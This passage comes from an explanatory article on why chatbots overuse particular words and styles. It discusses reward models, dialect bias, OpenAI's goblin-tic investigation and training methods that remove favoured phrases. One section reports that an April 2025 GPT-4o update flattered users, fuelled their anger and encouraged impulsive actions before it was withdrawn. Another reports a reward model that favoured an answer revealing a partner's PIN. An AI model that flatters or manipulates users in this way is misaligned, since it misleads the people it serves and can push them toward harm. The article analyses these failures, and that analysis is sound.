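| Reward model, Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 65% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 76% |

On this rough comparison, which Zamaraeva and colleagues did not make, the two smallest models' preference matches people's, and that of the two larger models is two to five times as strong. It is rough because the raters judged whole answers to everyday requests, while the models scored single sentences from research papers. Answers with "rather than" may also have been better in ways that length doesn't capture. The equivalent shares for the reward models are valid only if nobody rescaled their scores.

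A preference in the data also did not reliably make the model use a phrase more often. GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 slightly favoured answers with "rather than", by odds of 1.09. At a *β* of 0.1, the formula predicts that training would make such answers about 2.4 times as likely relative to the rest. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write papers from real titles and abstracts after each stage of training. With titles from 2019, it used the phrase 40 times per million words after supervised fine-tuning, 90 times after DPO and 40 times at the end. With titles from 2026, the rate fell from 440 to 220 and then 210. Only a few of the papers contained the phrase, so these rates are imprecise, but they show no consistent sign of the predicted increase.

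The standard that judges apply may matter as well as their taste. The models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers received randomly assigned instructions, and telling them to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% compared with telling them to be helpful. Asking raters to reward honesty could therefore favour the phrase. OpenAI's researchers similarly suspected that asking for epistemic humility had taught InstructGPT to hedge.

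### How reward models treat a dialect

The dialect explanation holds only if reward models respond to differences between varieties of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and on what the study calls White Mainstream English, or standard American English. Some were chatbots trained with DPO, for which the researchers scored an answer by how much more probable DPO had made it. This score comes from rearranging the optimum formula to give the reward.

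They began with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules of grammar and spelling to convert all the text into African American Language. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored the answer that supplied a PIN higher when the same request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

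All 17 models also scored mainstream answers higher than the same answers converted to African American Language. The conversion may explain some of this gap, because speakers had rated the naturalness of text from the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues therefore tested 2,365 pairs, mostly from Twitter, in which people had written both versions. On these pairs, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. The researchers had no prompts for these texts, so they left the prompt empty, which may have affected the scores.

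Reward models are sensitive to dialect, but they don't consistently favour one dialect when the text is natural. These results aren't direct evidence about "delve", because African American Language differs from mainstream English in grammar, not just in how often people use a standard word.

A more direct test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one using Nigerian raters' choices and the other using British raters' choices, and check whether only the first favoured "delve".

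### Telling an error from a learned taste

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain "intricate". To test whether it learned this from raters' taste, researchers would need the people whose judgments trained it to make many choices between texts that differ only in that word. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert those choices into a reward gap, which researchers could compare with the model's. If the raters chose "intricate" 52.4% of the time and the model's gap was about 0.1, the model would have learned their taste accurately, and any large increase in the chatbot's use of the word would have to come from optimisation. A gap of 0.5 would correspond to a 62% preference, which would be an exaggeration of the raters' taste, or simply an error if they had no preference.

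None of the audits meets all these conditions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used different raters from those behind the training data, and Zamaraeva and colleagues did not ask people to choose between their altered sentences. Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs would be an easy place to start, since each already has about 135 human choices and anyone can run a public reward model on them. A faithful model should produce an average gap near 0.1. A larger gap would suggest that the model exaggerates the human preference, but it could also mean that the model's own raters had different tastes from Juzek and Ward's.

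To find the source of a reward model's mistaken preference for "intricate", researchers could adjust the training comparisons so that answers containing the word win exactly half the time, including among answers of similar quality, and then retrain the model. If the preference disappeared, it had come from the comparisons, probably because the word tended to appear in good answers. If the preference remained, it more likely came from the model that the reward model was built from.

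A reward model could also judge every pair of answers correctly and still produce a chatbot that people find tiresome. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest this for "rather than", because a rater who compares two answers never sees the phrase recur across a long text. Two of the researchers judged single uses from 2026 papers without knowing the source, and found 8% and 12% of them annoying. But the average paper had eight uses, so they estimated that about half of the papers contained at least one that would annoy a given reader. Raters might also like the first "intricate" they meet and dislike the tenth. Researchers could test this by showing raters sets of ten answers, with the word in one answer or in all ten. If raters liked the word in single answers but not in the full set, correcting the reward model's scores for single answers would not solve the problem, so developers would need judgments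 of many answers together.

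## Developers' own investigations of changes in style

Outside researchers can audit public reward models, but they have to guess how closely these resemble the ones used to train ChatGPT. A developer can look at the rewards it used and the answers its model wrote during training. OpenAI did this after ChatGPT began to mention goblins for no good reason.

### Goblins in the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting frequencies,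 so these increases can't be converted to occurrences per million and compared with the figures for "delve".

After the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of creatures. OpenAI found that these were especially common in responses to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Each personality has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures.

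Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how lopsided this is:

Nerdy answers: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all other answers: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

Nerdy answers were therefore about 78 times as likely as other answers to mention a goblin, assuming no answer did so more than once. If Nerdy answers with goblins averaged two mentions and other answers with goblins averaged one, the figure would be 39.

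This difference may not have come from training. A prompt that asks for playfulness might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. So OpenAI also looked at answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding tool, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

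Both groups of answers responded to the same tasks, so fantasy games can't explain that result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. A reward with no preference would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about once in 75 tries. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in score was.

The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which often contained the word "goblin". To test this, researchers could replace each goblin with an equally playful image that involves no creature and score the answer again. Training would make answers with goblins more probable whether the reward favoured the word itself or playfulness.

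OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the scores came from a model trained on human choices or from a chatbot applying written criteria, so raters who enjoy whimsy may have had some influence. The annotators' dialect is a much less likely source. "Goblin" is an ordinary word wherever English is spoken, and two-thirds of its mentions fell in just 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, while a word from the annotators' own English should have turned up throughout.

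### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. To investigate, it tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from one in 50 to three in 50, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from one in 4,000 to three in 4,000.

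The formula that converts a reward gap into a change in odds doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one kind of request can change its answers to others. OpenAI concludes that the evidence suggests such a transfer. Another reward that favoured goblins under every prompt could also have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such test.

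Developers can also spread a habit by reusing a model's answers as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic. The model then produces the tic more often during reinforcement learning, and some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples starts out with the habit, and further rewards can strengthen it.

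Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and reinforcement learning triples the rate. If the next model learns from those answers, it starts at three in 1,000, and the same reward could raise the rate to nine. Removing the reward before the second round would stop the growth, but the rate could stay at three in 1,000 because the answers it learns from still contain goblins.

OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, likewise defines a tic by how weakly it relates to what the context requires, so mentioning a frog in an answer about ponds would not count.

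This history complicates the timing test for the imitation explanation. Goblins would already be frequent in a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning, but the examples could contain them because a reward had favoured them in an earlier model. Someone who counted goblins at that stage could therefore be wrong to rule out reward as the cause. Marker words could have the same kind of history, so finding one in the example answers isn't enough to identify its original source.

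### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, but it still used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

That increase fits the idea that the habit spread through example answers. However, OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 with the faulty reward before discovering the problem, so the increase doesn't show how much imitation alone contributed.

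GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is no evidence that the changes to training worked. If former Nerdy users began receiving answers that mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model. A better test would be a model trained entirely after OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, but the post gives no figures for such a model.

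OpenAI resorted to an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the model must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick from the day before OpenAI's explanation. He assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, since developers usually keep such prompts as short as possible.

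OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the instruction and count how often it mentions the creatures. They can't check the rest of the account this way because the rewards, training answers and usage figures are private.

### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had blamed a flattering tone on changes in its rewards. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

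OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reminded him of a good report on a technical outage.

According to the longer account, reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

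A change in weights can reverse the result even if each signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. The total difference depends on the weights:

weights of 0.8 and 0.2: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

weights of 0.6 and 0.4: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

Training makes flattery rarer with the first weights and more common with the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

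OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the user ratings, so the evidence for the cause is weaker than in the goblin case, where the company found a preference in one reward. OpenAI also didn't count words, so the case is more relevant to chatbots' eager tone than to their vocabulary.

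People's own preferences seem to have contributed. The small group of users who tried the update early appeared to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had found that the model "felt" slightly off. The ratings came from ordinary ChatGPT users, so this account does not depend on the English of paid annotators.

Users may have liked flattery in one answer and tired of it later. The Vox writer Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side tests but become unbearable when they are everywhere. She compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then met a public backlash. Zamaraeva and colleagues similarly suggested that "rather than" bothers readers more when it recurs. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which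 gives the idea some support.

The longer post also says that OpenAI's example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from "humans or existing models". In 2025, OpenAI was therefore already training models on answers written by other models, which is how it thinks goblins later spread.

### What other developers have disclosed

No other developer seems to have published a comparable investigation, although several companies have acknowledged their chatbots' verbal habits or described how they try to prevent them.

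Meta cut back the emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in Llama 3's training data, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't trace these habits to a cause. Meta also used a reward model to help select example answers. It treated an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a version of Llama gave it full marks. If 10% of candidate answers contained "nuanced" but 15% of those in the top quarter did, selecting by reward would make the word more common in the examples, and the model could pick it up by imitation. Meta doesn't report whether this happened. The two scores often disagreed, so selecting by Llama's marks may have let in many answers with lower reward-model scores.

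Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that such words come across as disingenuous. Anthropic published this remedy without explaining why the model overuses them. Like the goblin instruction in Codex, it acts on the finished model and does not change the training.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists other habits, including em dashes, "wedge", "belt and suspenders" and Commonwealth spellings. Spellings such as "colour" fit the dialect explanation better than "goblin" does, because they belong to particular varieties of English. But they are standard in Britain, Nigeria, India and many other countries, and "belt and suspenders" is American (the British say "belt and braces"). Anthropic doesn't give a cause for the spellings or the phrase. The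 list is weak evidence, because the model compiled it from staff discussions about the model, and Anthropic warns that its models tend to produce overly neat accounts.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, tried to prevent the model from learning to open its answers with praise. Breunig (2025) explains in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* that one copy of the model wrote answers and another compared them in pairs against written criteria. The judging copy had first learned from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean reports that the criteria included a ban on opening praise. A developer can therefore write a style rule directly into a reward, without asking raters about each answer. However, Moonshot could penalise only the habits it had thought of, and a ban on opening praise wouldn't stop the judge from favouring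 "intricate".

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about em dashes. heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that the company knew about the problem but had not understood it. OpenAI's chief executive then announced that ChatGPT would obey users who told it to avoid the dashes, but the default didn't change. A company can explain a habit only after finding its cause, so the published explanations may be unrepresentative. The goblin habit was easier to trace than most because it was concentrated in one personality with its own reward.

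### Could "delve" have the same origin?

The goblin case is good evidence that a reward can turn a word into a conspicuous habit, even if the word has no connection to annotators' English. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the habit then spread through example answers. Both conclusions rest on OpenAI's analysis of its own data, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting an awkward fault as one it had understood and fixed.

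"Delve" may have become common in a different way. The public account of InstructGPT describes one general reward model trained on raters' rankings, with no special reward for a playful personality. If that model gave higher scores to answers containing "delve", it could have learned to do so from the raters' own preferences. A fault in one company's reward also wouldn't explain why Llama 3.2 overuses many of the same marker words as ChatGPT. For that, Meta's models would need to have been trained on text written by ChatGPT, or with rewards that favoured similar words.

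OpenAI could examine "delve" as it examined "goblin", if it still has the data and reward models from 2022. It would compare answers to the same prompt with and without the word and check which ones the reward model scored higher. It could also count the word in the example answers and look up who wrote them. If annotators had used "delve" heavily, their countries would matter, and the dialect explanation would be much stronger. If the word was rare in the examples and the reward model favoured it, OpenAI could then check whether the raters had favoured it too.

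## How the favoured words change between model generations

OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins partly by tracking how the word became more common from one model to the next. Outsiders can make a similar comparison for marker words by giving an older and a newer model the same task. The favoured words change quickly, so any explanation of "delve" must also account for the habits that came after it.

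### From "delves" to "underscore"

Juzek and Ward also gave GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, the same summaries and request that ChatGPT-3.5 had used to write its abstracts. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Human abstracts in PubMed, all years | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.32 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| delve | 0.98 | 19.46 | 18.17 |
| groundbreaking | 1.02 | 38.92 | 17.56 |
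| showcasing | 0.75 | 30.19 | 58.14 |
| realm | 2.27 | 10.74 | 54.51 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| garnered | 2.74 | 20.80 | 173.21 |
| underscores | 4.91 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
| underscore | 7.91 | 18.12 | 1,365.08 |

"Delves" became an eighth as common, while "underscore" became 75 times as common. The three forms of "underscore", including "underscoring", appear about 2,700 times per million words in GPT-4o-mini's abstracts, or roughly once in every two abstracts.

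The combined rate of Juzek and Ward's 21 marker words rose from about 1,100 per million in ChatGPT-3.5 to 4,200 per million in a different model. Juzek and Ward chose the words partly because ChatGPT-3.5 overused them, so one might have expected a lower rate in the other model. Even without the forms of "underscore", the rate rose by half.

The frequency of "delve" hardly changed, while "delves", "delved" and "delving" all became much rarer. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini mostly stopped using an opening formula, such as "This study delves into", but still used the verb elsewhere. This is a guess, because Juzek and Ward don't report where in the abstracts the word appeared.

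The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the changes. OpenAI may have intervened, the people giving feedback may have reacted to the overuse, or the method may have affected the results, because GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries that GPT-3.5 had written. If some of those summaries contained "delves", GPT-4o-mini may have copied the word, in which case its own rate would be even lower than 23. But both models read the same summaries, so it is hard to see how the summaries could produce a 75-fold difference in "underscore".

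The instructions may also have affected the results, since Juzek and Ward told GPT-4o-mini that it was a "world-leading scientist". However, they got much the same results in a smaller check with GPT-4o, where they also tried the role of a helpful assistant. The comparison covers only one task, and some of the differences may come from the models' sizes rather than their release dates.

### Why "delve" declined in papers

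"Delve" also became rarer in published abstracts, but a change in the models is only one possible cause. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words by month in about 1.29 million abstracts posted to the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall after March and April 2024, when researchers and social media users were publicly naming such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Hubarava and Ineichen's abstracts show the same surge and fall for "delve".

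Authors may have started deleting the word, or newer models may have supplied it less often. A rough formula separates the two:

extra uses in papers = share of papers written with a chatbot × chatbot's rate × share of its uses that authors keep

Geng and Trotta think the authors' choices matter most. Another team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but the decline had already begun when OpenAI released that model in May 2024, and a new model should take time to show up in papers. The timing is evidence against GPT-4o as the cause, but it doesn't rule out an earlier change of model. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, so researchers could have been moving away from GPT-3.5 well before GPT-4o arrived.

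Juzek and Ward's counts allow a better test, though neither team made the comparison. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" less than its predecessor did, so a change of model and deliberate avoidance would both make that word rarer in papers. But it used "intricate" almost twice as often. If researchers had switched to models like GPT-4o-mini and kept the same share of its words, "intricate" should have become more common in papers. It became rarer, as did "realm" and "showcasing", which GPT-4o-mini also used more. Avoidance explains those declines much better than a change of model does, although the evidence is limited because nobody knows which models researchers used for these abstracts.

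Authors can reduce a chatbot's use of a word by telling it to avoid that word. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise real abstracts, once with no restriction and once with an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The instruction made the four words less common but did not eliminate them. Such instructions can therefore lower the word counts in published papers even when the model stays the same.

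Avoidance also helps to explain why some words did not decline. By January 2025, the two studies that had drawn attention to words such as "intricate" and "pivotal" had 87 and 58 citations, while Geng and Trotta's earlier study, which named "significant" and "additionally", had 11. Fewer researchers had therefore heard that "significant" and "additionally" were suspicious. Both words are also so common in science that a reader would hardly notice an extra use. Geng and Trotta mention both reasons, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

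### Em dashes, "rather than" and "not X but Y"

By 2025, readers were watching for punctuation and sentence patterns as well as words. The em dash, the long dash that sets off a phrase, drew particular suspicion. Most keyboards have no key for it, so a person needs a shortcut, a menu or an automatic correction, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the mark has become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for press releases from the US Congress.

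For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one writer used dashes more often than any of these models. A high count in one text is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

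Freeburg traces chatbots' em dash habit to markdown, a notation that uses symbols such as hyphens and asterisks to mark lists and headings. In his account, models learn from markdown that dashes separate units of meaning, and feedback from raters then strengthens the tendency. When he asked for flowing prose without markdown, headings and lists almost disappeared, but em dashes persisted in several models. This could happen without any link to markdown, because the em dash is ordinary punctuation and asking for plain prose doesn't rule it out. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* suggests a simpler source, the heavily edited professional prose in the training data, possibly combined with a reward for setting ideas off clearly.

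Freeburg compared only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its finished version. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and post-training reduced the rate to zero. If its ten essays were about 1,000 words each, that is around five dashes in total, which is weak evidence of a general tendency in base models. The comparison shows that post-training can remove em dashes completely, but not that it made them common in GPT-4.1, whose base model is not public.

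Zamaraeva and colleagues measured how often several generations of models used contrasting phrases. Like Tülu 3, these models wrote papers from real titles and abstracts. The table shows occurrences per million words in first drafts based on papers from 2019.

| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original human authors | 110 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1,620 | 220 |
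| GPT-6-sol | 1,980 | 1,230 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 890 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 720 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 750 | 70 |

The Claude models worked from 45 of the papers and the GPT models from 200, so small differences between the companies mean little. Within OpenAI's models, however, GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than people had in 2019, and GPT-5.6-sol used it about 20 times as often as GPT-4o. The cause must have arisen or grown after GPT-4o.

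"Not X but Y", the pattern readers complain about most, rose only from 97 to 126 per million words in published papers on language technology between 2019 and 2026, while "rather than" became seven times as common. Authors may be deleting "not X but Y" because it is notorious, as they seem to have done with "intricate", or chatbots may seldom use it in research papers. It is clearly a chatbot habit in other kinds of writing. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found "It's not X, it's Y" about six times as often in some models' stories as in human writing.

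One phrase can also become rarer while a similar one becomes more common. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 1,980 to 1,840 per million, but "X, not Y" rose from 1,230 to 1,770. The total went up, so a drop in one phrase doesn't mean the model has stopped defining things by what they are not. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked individual sentences and found that the model seldom swapped one form directly for the other.

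### Habits shared across companies

Chatbots from different companies are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so most of the difference is in word choice. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". According to the Reuters Institute, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka found a similar contrast in texts about diabetes, where ChatGPT wrote "glucose" and Gemini wrote "blood sugar".

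These differences don't rule out a shared set of marker words. Two models could both use "underscore" far more than people do and still differ in how often they write "certainly". Sun and colleagues compared models only with each other, so their classifier could not have detected a habit that all five shared equally.

They also looked for resemblances by training the classifier on answers from five of six models, then making it assign the sixth model's answers to one of those five. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. This could mean that other companies had trained on text from ChatGPT. But the classifier had no "none of these" option, and ChatGPT's style may just be closest to the average.

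A model trained on another's answers evidently takes on much of its style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterwards, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also trained one copy of a third model, Qwen, on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

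In fiction, overused phrases can also differ by company. Paech and colleagues had models write 2,000 stories each and found that these phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The ratio is so high partly because people rarely use the name, but annotators' everyday English cannot explain why the model favours it.

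If companies were training on one another's outputs, a habit should appear first in one company's model and later in others, and those later models should also use words that the first company's newer models have dropped. For example, OLMo 3, which trained partly on GPT-3.5's answers, might still use "delves" long after GPT-4o-mini had largely stopped. Habits don't always spread, though, since Llama produced no em dashes while GPT-4.1, Claude and DeepSeek produced many.

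### Removing the habits by further training

Paech and colleagues tried to train overused phrases out of finished models. In their method, the model writes until a phrase on a list appears. A program then goes back to the first token of the phrase and collects other tokens that would fit there. If a story reads "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", that name becomes the rejected choice, and "Nadia" and "Freya" might be among the preferred ones. Training raises the scores of the preferred tokens and lowers the score of the rejected one, with penalties for changing the scores of the rest of the vocabulary. The training signal switches off once a preferred token's score is ahead of the rejected token's by a set margin.

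The researchers compared this method, which they call final token preference optimization (FTPO), with DPO on the same choices. They used GPT-5 to score writing quality out of 100.

| Model and method | Phrases on the list | Reduction in their use | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 67.8 → 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.8 → 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 67.8 → 63.0 |
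| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 67.8 → 54.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, FTPO | 1,000 | 89% | 72.9 → 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO | 1,000 | 66% | 64.3 → 63.2 |

Changing only a model's final layers can remove many of these habits. For Gemma, Paech and colleagues changed only the last five layers and the output layer, which scores each possible next token. For Llama, they changed only the output layer, because the model began to repeat itself when they trained more of it. This still removed two-thirds of the listed phrases. The models must therefore already have had suitable alternatives available.

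The preferences were strong, though. In one set of runs on Gemma, training lowered the rejected tokens' scores by 3.93 on average and raised the preferred ones' by 1.23. The odds of one token against another depend on the exponential of the difference in their scores, so this is a change of about:

*e*<sup>3.93 + 1.23</sup> ≈ 170-fold

When the researchers removed the margin that stops training early, use of the listed phrases fell by 98%, but the quality score dropped sharply, to 20. A much stronger penalty for changing the tokens' scores protected quality but reduced use of the phrases by only 56%.

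These results show little about where the habits came from, since the method would work on a phrase learned from raters as well as on one copied from another model. They also cover only the phrases on the list, and a model could develop new favourites, much as GPT-6-sol's revisions used more of one contrast and less of another. But the range of vocabulary in Gemma's stories stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level under FTPO, which suggests that the model did not simply rely on a few substitutes.

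### What each explanation would lead one to expect

If models had learned their favourite words from the dialect of a stable group of annotators, later models should have kept the same favourites. A dialect changes little in two years, yet "delves" became eight times rarer. The dialect explanation can still be right only if, for some other reason, training began to amplify different words from that dialect.

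OpenAI may have hired annotators in different countries between the two models, and new annotators could bring new words. But copying their English would not by itself explain why GPT-4o-mini uses the three forms of "underscore" 2,700 times per million words, when human abstracts contain them about 16 times per million. A change of country also does not explain the em dash very well, because annotators typing into a web form would rarely produce a character that their keyboards lack, unless they pasted text from elsewhere.

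Raters' tastes could have changed even if the workforce stayed the same. People who had learned to associate "delve" with chatbots might have begun to reject it, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have done. But OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, only a few months after "delve" became notorious, and "intricate" became more common despite being notorious too. The size of the change in "underscore" is a weaker objection than it looks, because a slight shift in what raters chose could in principle have been enough to cause it. Under the formula for optimisation, multiplying a word's odds by 75 requires a preference of about 61% at a *β* of 0.1, and only about 52% at 0.02.

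A new reward signal would produce sudden changes in words that have little to do with each other or with anyone's dialect, as one did with goblins. Zamaraeva and colleagues' analysis of UltraFeedback offers some experimental support. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest that favoured "rather than" also raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%. The models and prompts were otherwise comparable, so changing the standard alone can move a model from one construction to another. However, these standards were set in a prompt, and a reward used in training might act differently. The reward explanation is also hard for outsiders to refute, because they cannot inspect the reward and almost any change in vocabulary would fit one.

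If models pick up favoured words by training on other models' output, a model should share the habits of whichever version it learned from. Tülu 3 learned partly from GPT-4o's answers, and neither model overuses "rather than". Llama 3.2 used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, much closer to ChatGPT-3.5's 89 than to GPT-4o-mini's 2,700, although it was completing half-finished abstracts and the other two were writing whole ones. Both cases fit copying from older models, but they would also fit no copying at all. Copying can only spread a habit that already exists. ChatGPT-3.5 used "underscore" too rarely in its abstracts for a later model to have learned from them to use it 75 times as often, so the first model with that habit must have acquired it some other way.
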